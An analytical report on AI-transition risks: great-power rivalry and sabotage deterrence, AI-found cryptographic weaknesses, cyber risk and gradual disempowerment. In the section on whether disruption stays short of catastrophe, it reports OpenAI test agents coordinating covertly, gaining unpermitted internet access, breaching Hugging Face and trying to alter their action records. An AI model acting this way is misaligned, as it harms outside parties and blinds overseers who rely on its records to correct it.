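Governments can repeal a moratorium fairly easily, but distrust can outlast the policy that caused it. American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although high costs and slower growth in demand also contributed. A serious AI accident could similarly harden public opinion. Polls from 2026 do not show this yet, since most Americans still want AI development to continue, but more slowly.

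## Rivalry between states

President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears giving China an advantage. But China or another rival might attack if the United States seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. The likelihood of an attack depends on how much power AI would shift, how quickly, and whether the two governments could make a deal that both would keep.

### Why a shift in power can lead to war

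War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off than fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why states may still fail to agree, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Its rival foresees this and may fight while it still has the advantage.

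Suppose a rising state and a declining one share land that yields 100 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the rising state has a 20% chance of winning, and the winner keeps the land for both periods. War destroys 10% of the value, which leaves 180 of the original 200. On average, fighting would give the rising state 36 and the declining state 144. A peaceful split of 50 and 150 would be better for both.

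The rising state cannot guarantee that split. By the second period its chance of winning a war will be 80%, so it could get 72 by fighting (80% of 90) and will accept no less. That leaves the declining state at most 28. Even if it received all 100 in the first period, its total would be 128, less than the 144 it expects from fighting immediately, so it attacks.

Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is

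δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the total present and future value of what the states are dividing. M₁ and M₂ are the amounts that the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the rising state's gain in strength over one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, with δ equal to 1, the left side is 36 and the right side is 20. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only to 60%, the left side would be 18 and a deal would be possible.

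If the rivalry has no end date and the states care a great deal about the future, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the sudden, permanent rise in one state's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys.

| Share of value that war destroys | Rise in the chance of winning above which war breaks out |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 25% | 33 points |
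| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

The table assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift as before it. On that assumption, it seems to rule out a preventive war between nuclear powers, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what most governments value. But if one state were about to become able to disarm the other with little damage to itself, the other would soon have nothing left to bargain with, and even a ruinous war might seem better than waiting. Whether AI could cause such a war therefore depends largely on whether it could let one state neutralise another's nuclear weapons.

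### Whether AI could shift power that far

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence. It gives a better than even chance that the only state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning power the rest of the world could not resist. No foreign government could then punish that state for breaking earlier promises. The post adds that rivals may also fight because they misjudge each other. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is.

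The political scientist James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war informs both Powell and the post, doubts that AI would bring such an advantage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without having tested the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and an AI-driven economic boom would not change that.

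*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy research institute IAPS, similarly concludes that dozens of warheads might survive even if an attacker used miniature drones to jam missile launchers. These arguments are strong for AI that resembles present systems but works better and faster, but weaker for AI far beyond human ability. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to a machine that could control the minds of a country's leaders.

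Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what governments expect from AI than on what it can do. According to the newsletter Import AI, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to change the balance of power quickly and to give the first state to develop it a lasting lead. Anyone advising a government therefore faces a dilemma, because a convincing warning about AI's power could make war more likely.

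### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for managing this danger comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one country sole control of superintelligence. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from starting such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

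The threatened attacks escalate in steps, each of which gives the other side a chance to stop. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and move on to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that AI projects are easy targets for sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that produce too much heat to hide easily underground. Their chips come from a fragile supply chain, and security at most AI companies is lax. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because sabotage stops the project before it can threaten anyone, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

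Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will end up making such threats anyway and want to make them safer. They propose that governments tell each other which projects they would attack and how, put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and eventually allow inspections.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past sabotage of nuclear programmes by the Allies in wartime Germany, by the United States and Israel in Iran, and by the United States in North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage does not reliably stop a determined government.

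### Objections to sabotage and the replies

A state can deter a rival's AI project only if it can detect it. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies and satellites can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost relatively little to train. Conversely, if China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it. Each side could also strike early for fear that the other was about to make the same mistake.

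Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race dangerous with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI, an institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, calls the second point circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A government needs to be able to detect a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it, but under MAIM it would gain the means of detection only by making the threat. The first point is fair but does not show that MAIM would make the race safer.

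Governments would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI objects that this is very late. It also argues that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps each too small to justify an attack. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a foreign intelligence service would not have that access.

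Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Although they have never defined the threshold precisely, no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because a training run is not obvious to everyone in the way a blackout is. MIRI would instead restrict making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Inspectors could check such limits more easily, but the world would have to give up or delay many of AI's benefits.

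Sabotage might also fail. A developer can reload a saved copy of a model from before the damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed progress. If sabotage delayed each country's work by three months a year, both would advance at three-quarters of their former speed, and neither would have a reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful, and that a state that continued and fortified its data centres would reveal its intentions.

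Fortification could be dangerous, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that look like preparation to seek dominance. This would be difficult for states, because the same protection keeps out thieves and criminals.

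The threat of retaliation may not deter the losing side either. Mueller notes that a state falling behind might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its rival's more valuable one.

RAND has since proposed a less confrontational approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. This strategy would neither win the race nor slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of attack. Resilience makes sabotage less tempting because the sabotage is less likely to work. But it would reassure a rival only if that rival could also protect itself, since a leader with well-protected data centres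 can race ahead with less risk of attack.

### How timelines change the incentives

Powell's condition concerns how far power shifts before states can strike a new bargain. If war destroys 10% of the value at stake, a sudden 60-point rise in one side's chance of winning leads to war. The same rise in ten steps of six points need not lead to war, because the states can adjust their bargain after each step. If AI strengthened armies over thirty years, states could make many adjustments, but they would have time for very few under the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, which puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

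A near date for transformative AI also makes waiting more dangerous. If a government thinks its rival has a 5% chance of a decisive breakthrough each year, it can spend a year gathering better intelligence at a 5% risk. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the same delay is much harder to justify.

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can make governments more or less willing to act. Most forecasts give some chance of a breakthrough within a year or two, and a government that plans for the worst may act on that chance even if it expects a much later date. But leaders may hesitate to risk war over a danger that could be distant or imaginary, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

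Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks a long period of ambiguity before AGI would be the most dangerous phase, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed, but states in a race have strong reasons to keep secrets. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, warns that speed also leads companies to neglect safety and security.

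The incentive to attack is weaker if the leader is only slightly ahead. In late 2026 the best publicly released Chinese models were some months behind their American counterparts. American companies also had stronger models that they had not released, so the true gap was probably larger. If China is six months behind and time horizons double every four months, the leading American AI can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the leading Chinese AI can. That advantage is real but far from enough to disarm a nuclear power.

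China might also gain more from copying American research than from sabotaging it, since an attack would damage the work it hoped to copy. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or reproduce the results, and then put them to better use.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Even a constant lag matters more as progress speeds up, because if AI improves twice as fast, a six-month lag is as large a gap in capability as a one-year lag was before. Fearon notes, however, that a new weapon still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions about how to use it. A few months' lead in AI models may therefore produce a much smaller lead in military power.

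### What states had done by late 2026

Governments can try to hold back a rival's AI through economic coercion, covert sabotage or open conflict. Only economic coercion has clearly happened.

| Action | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic coercion | Refusing to supply advanced chips | In use by the United States against China |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoiling a training run | No publicly confirmed case against a rival's AI project |
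| Open conflict | Missile strikes on data centres | No known case of a state going to war to stop a rival's AI |

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and, to close this gap, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more.

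Chip controls are much less likely than sabotage to start a war, and a government can lift them as part of a deal. But if they work, they lengthen the American lead, which gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear what the United States will do with it. They also encourage China to develop its own chips, which would weaken the controls over time.

The American government has used the same powers on an American company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these interventions as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

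These powers could help with the commitment problem, because a government that can withdraw a model within its own borders could in principle keep a promise of restraint. They would not be enough to convince a rival, since the June restrictions lasted 19 days and foreign governments cannot easily tell whether a company is still using a withdrawn model for its own research.

The absence of confirmed sabotage is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a well-hidden attack could look like an ordinary hardware fault. A war that began for other reasons could also lead to open attacks on AI facilities. In Mueller's example of a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so such a war could halt much of AI development even if neither side intended it.

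## Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures

Criminals or a malfunctioning AI system could cause power grids, hospitals and banks to fail even in peacetime. AI that finds software weaknesses helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Even if defenders gain more in the long run, fixes take time to reach old systems, so a sudden improvement in AI could create a dangerous period before then.

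### The period between discovery and repair

Suppose a company uses AI to find a flaw in its own product. The company needs R months to repair every copy, and attackers need L months to find the same flaw. If L is less than R, some customers are exposed for R − L months. The repair times in this table are illustrative.

| Attackers find the flaw after | Web browser (1 month to repair) | Hospital network (12 months) | Old industrial equipment (96 months) |
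|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Not exposed | Not exposed | 72 months |
| 6 months | Not exposed | 6 months | 90 months |
| 1 month | Not exposed | 11 months | 95 months |
| The same day | 1 month | 12 months | 96 months |

Faster discovery by attackers matters most for systems like the hospital network, which go from being safe to being exposed for most of a year. The old equipment is exposed for years in every row, and only faster repair helps much. If attackers took 24 months to find the flaw, halving the repair time to 48 months would cut the exposed period by two-thirds.

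Better AI shortens L because attackers can use it. It can also write repairs, but someone still has to test them, and a hospital cannot switch off its machines whenever an update arrives. A very capable new model may also find more flaws at once than a repair team can handle, which lengthens R for the flaws repaired last.

### The harm that forecasters expect

In Wave 9 of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event does occur, experts and superforecasters give a one in four chance that it happens by 2031 and an even chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the experts' 62% gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

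Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems that use AI ranked next, above transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Preventing misuse would therefore remove only part of the risk.

The forecast's threshold is low compared with what would destabilise a society. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people without unsettling a country, and $100 billion is about 0.3% of a year's American output. The forecast suggests that at least one serious accident or attack is likely, but it is weak evidence of whether a society would struggle to recover.

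The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Experts' median forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts look cautious. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. That is more than the median forecast for rapid AI progress, though experts give a one in four chance of at least $93 billion in that case. Many panellists expected most of the growth to come from deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages. Those who forecast high losses thought AI would favour attackers, because old systems and human habits are hard to change. Even $70 billion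 would be about 0.2% of American output, so ordinary cybercrime is more likely to be a growing cost than a cause of general instability. An attack that stopped payments or electricity could do damage far greater than the amount of money stolen.

### Weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet

The clearest case of a gap between discovery and repair became public in December 2026. Websites, banks and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on secret keys and check each other's signatures. Its security depends on mathematical problems that seem to take too long to solve in practice, such as finding the factors of a huge number. Nobody has proved that these problems are that hard, and AI had just become very good at mathematics. Governments were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

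On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for rapid upgrades. Eight large technology companies endorsed the call. On the same day, the NSA separately described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

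Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

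In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) adds that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would explain why officials saw a serious problem but no immediate danger.

Outsiders do not know which methods are affected. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that one cryptography engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were at risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that one of these curves was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even when an attack is too slow to matter in practice. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, because the NSA had recommended the same alternatives in earlier guidance.

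The uncertainty itself had effects. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, which depend on digital signatures, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. An American official felt the need to tell the public that bank accounts were not being drained and that nobody had to hoard food. Officials face a dilemma because vague warnings spread alarm, but making them more precise helps attackers.

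### How long the repair will take

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Most organisations will take much longer. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order in June gave American agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Britain's target for its most important systems is the start of 2031. If a hostile government found the same weaknesses at the start of 2029, the two AI companies would have been safe for 18 months, but parts of the American government could remain exposed for another six years. NIST, the American standards agency, has said it will soon publish a faster timetable.

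Deadlines may also slip. Hurst gives the example of a security upgrade to the internet's address system that federal agencies were supposed to complete by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, some federal addresses still lack it. Some equipment bought today may run for 20 years, and changing its encryption may require replacing a circuit board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some of this equipment may be impossible to secure later.

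Upgrading encryption will come too late to protect some secrets, however soon it happens. The NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read once they can. If a diplomatic message has to stay secret for ten years and a rival learns to break its encryption in five, a recording made today will expose it, even if both governments upgrade next year. Unlike a bank outage, this harm is permanent. A practical attack on digital signatures would be more dangerous for infrastructure, because an attacker could pass off a harmful software update as genuine.

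Rushed upgrades could take important systems offline, so some infrastructure failures in the next few years may come from the upgrades rather than from attacks. Soghoian cites a recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc that network changes can cause, and compares the upgrades to the Y2K repairs, for which programmers had years to prepare.

### Whether to keep looking for weaknesses

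VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause and supported early testing, saying that it gives defenders time to act.

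*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the fullest argument for continuing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure, so that experts have time to assess a discovery and prepare repairs, but she opposes slowing the research. People trust a method because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, but her argument does not depend on it.

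For example, suppose repairs take 48 months after defenders learn of a weakness, and a rival would find it without help in 36 months.

- If American companies find it now and keep it secret, systems are exposed for 12 months.
- If they find it now and the rival steals the result after six months, systems are exposed for 42 months.
- If they stop looking and defenders learn of the weakness only when the rival uses it, systems are exposed for at least 48 months.

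Research shortens the exposed period even after a theft, although the theft makes that period start much sooner. Research would instead create a new danger if the rival would never have found the weakness alone, but that seems unlikely because two American companies made such discoveries separately and the best public Chinese models are only months behind. Goldwasser's case is therefore strong, provided companies protect their findings and owners start repairs promptly.

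### AI agents and outside systems

An AI system can also cause a breach that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. This was one of several recent breaches involving advanced models, and some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for limits on AI in response. These incidents happened at companies with unusual expertise in AI, so a hospital or power company that gave an agent similar freedom would probably take longer to notice a problem.

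Deliberate attacks are also growing. Bengio and colleagues found more evidence in early 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, though much of it came from AI companies' own analyses. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that serious AI-enabled attacks were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning and saw hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security services and would profit from a rush to strengthen defences, but the intelligence agencies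 have no such financial interest.

### The case that AI will favour defenders

Defenders can inspect their own systems before attackers see them, and the makers of the best AI can give defenders early access to it. For example, OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. A six-month head start would be enough to protect any system its owner can repair in that time.

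The best evidence from 2026 concerns HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened it. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still a candidate for an American standard, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe’s post-quantum encryption race* (2026) reports that it was later withdrawn. No production system used HAWK, so nobody had to repair anything. If AI can test most new designs this thoroughly, fewer flaws will reach the public, and the number of old ones will fall as owners replace their equipment.

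The timing is also fortunate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is already choosing and installing new ones, unless AI undermines all the hard problems on which public-key methods could rest. However, in November Anthropic published theoretical results on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, and said they lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics. Using these results against real systems would take far more computing power than is realistic, but owners who install the new methods should make sure they can change them again.

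Human attention may also limit defenders. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it for a few hours against a weakened version. Subtler results are harder to check, because even when a computer can confirm a proof, an expert often has to check that it proves the statement that matters. If AI produces such findings faster than experts can assess them, defenders will struggle to decide what to repair first.

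These advantages go mainly to organisations that update their systems quickly. A cloud company with thousands of engineers may be safer within a year of a new model's release, while a water company that cannot replace its controllers until 2035 gets little benefit from knowing about a flaw in them. Until then, it can limit the damage from an attack by disconnecting the controllers from the internet and training staff to run the plant by hand.

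## Whether disruption stays short of catastrophe

Anyone who expects an unstable transition without a catastrophe assumes that societies can survive each shock and that they will recover before the next one arrives. History supports the first assumption better than the second.

### Why the damage might stay contained

Societies have absorbed very large shocks. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population, and social order survived it. West Germany and Japan lay in ruins in 1945, yet by the mid-1950s both had larger economies than before the war. These recoveries suggest that societies could absorb the shocks from AI too, but the weakest premise of that argument is that AI's shocks will resemble earlier ones. After every past disaster, governments and employers needed the survivors' work, which gave them a reason to feed, house and retrain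 people. AI that could do the work would weaken that reason. The historical record is also biased, because people can only look back on shocks that their societies survived.

A second argument is that early harm leads to protective measures. After thousands of American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, Congress created deposit insurance, and failures became far rarer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's account of Wave 9, some members of the LEAP panel similarly expected AI warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill 10% of humanity.

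The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a warning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. Nobody was hurt. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

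That is a fast response by one company, but protections also need to be in place before a larger failure of the same kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Governments rarely pass and enforce a new law that quickly. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the first such restriction will probably come after it. The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models did not count as one, because Anthropic had already released them.

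The third argument is that bottlenecks in adopting AI leave time to respond. This holds only if bottlenecks slow the harm at least as much as the defence, and Chan and colleagues describe a case where they slow the defence more. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject each recipient. In cybersecurity, by contrast, much of both the attack and the defence can run at the speed of software.

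Chan and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. AI may far exceed people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, giving societies time to adjust. AI could also speed up safety research and the work of government. How much time societies would have depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Using central estimates of how much progress research effort yields, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. At that speed, a law that took a year to pass would lag AI by ten years of progress at the present rate.

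### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which first appeared in 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could destroy a civilisation. The first is a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. The second is accumulative, with many lesser harms wearing down a society's resilience until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh lists manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and rights violations as harms that could combine in this way. On this view, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction may be looking at different stages of the same process.

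Shocks that a country's institutions could survive individually can still cause collapse if they come faster than the institutions recover. Suppose the institutions start with a strength of 100 and stop working below 30. Each shock lowers their strength by 20 points, and they regain 10 points a year. If a shock comes every two years, they recover fully each time. If one comes every year, the seventh takes them down to 20 and they stop working. That shock is no larger than the first, so someone who studied it alone would not understand why the institutions failed. If they could regain 20 points a year, they would recover fully between annual shocks.

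Kasirzadeh's argument has three premises: AI will cause many harms at once, the harms will reinforce one another, and societies will repair them more slowly than new ones arrive. The third is the weakest. Societies do repair damage, and Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could speed up adaptation, in which case societies would recover faster even as harms arrived faster. The theory is also hard to test, because a society heading for collapse and one that was coping would both go through a long run of recoverable crises.

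Germany between the wars shows how one shock can weaken the institutions needed to handle the next. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, a year when about 30% of German workers were unemployed. By the time the dictatorship that followed started a world war, the courts and parliament that might have stopped it had already lost their power.

AI could cause a similar sequence. Mass layoffs would cut the income-tax revenue that pays for unemployment benefits, and a government that voters no longer trusted would struggle to organise emergency repairs after a cyberattack. When one crisis makes another more likely, the chance of both can be much higher than if they were independent. If two independent crises each have a 20% chance, the chance of both is 4%. If the first raises the chance of the second to 60%, the chance of both is 12%.

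However, the United States and Britain went through the same slump and remained democracies, and the United States introduced deposit insurance and public pensions in response. A shock can strengthen institutions if they still work well enough to adapt. Germany's crises ended in war, but even that war fell short of the threshold for a catastrophe, and West Germany later recovered. The German case is better evidence that one crisis can lead to another than that a series of crises ends in permanent collapse.

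### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that involves no collapse at all. Its argument has four steps:

- Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy and create.
- AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of these roles.
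- Competition will push firms and states to make the substitution, because those that refuse will fall behind.
- People will then be unable to regain their influence, because each system that has stopped needing them also weakens their hold on the others.

Kulveit and colleagues link rulers' falling need for workers and soldiers to changes in the economy and culture. If firms replace most of their staff with AI, the government will get most of its taxes from those firms and have more reason to listen to them than to voters. It may then relax the rules that slowed the replacement of staff. People may also get more of their news, entertainment and company from AI, which would affect what they ask of their government. This could all happen without an AI planning it, and every step could be legal and popular while the economy keeps growing.

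Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in reply to the paper that this kind of failure is implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user intends. People with such assistants could ask where events were heading, learn that they were losing power, and get help to prevent it. Greenblatt worries more that a few people will deliberately use AI to seize power, which calls for different safeguards.

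The reply shows that the fourth step is the weakest, because people who see a slow loss of influence coming have many chances to stop it. American voters still had effective influence when they blocked data centres in November 2026. But good advice does not remove competitive pressure. A company whose AI warned it against replacing its staff might still replace them if its rivals were about to do the same, and a state might reason the same way about its army. The reply also depends on everyone having about equally capable assistants, whereas governments and large companies will probably have better ones. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most likely where people cannot act together, above all between rival states.

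### What the LEAP panel expects

In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, using the same 10% threshold as the 2022 tournament. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario but at least matches the best people in the rapid one. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall figures, which assume neither scenario.

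| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | |

The three rows are consistent with each other. LEAP's experts had earlier put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23% on average. If every other scenario carried only as much risk as the slow one, the combined chance of catastrophe by 2050 would be 1.9%, almost exactly the overall figure. With the same risk estimates but a 60% chance of rapid progress, it would be 3.4%.

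If progress is rapid, the experts' figures imply a 95% chance of reaching 2050 without an AI catastrophe and a 90% chance of reaching 2100 without one. These are upper limits on the chance of disruption without catastrophe, because they include futures in which the transition goes smoothly. The experts' 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050 gives another limit. That figure also counts any catastrophe, so subtracting the overall 2% chance of catastrophe leaves roughly a 60% chance of a disaster but no catastrophe. On these figures, only about one in 30 of the futures with a disaster also contains a catastrophe.

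The true chance of a destabilising transition could be far below 60%, because the threshold for such an event is so low. The panel forecast nothing that closely matches this category. Its nearest forecast is a 25% chance that two more large democracies become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid, five times its chance of a catastrophe by 2050. But if those regimes proved permanent, they would not count as a recoverable disruption.

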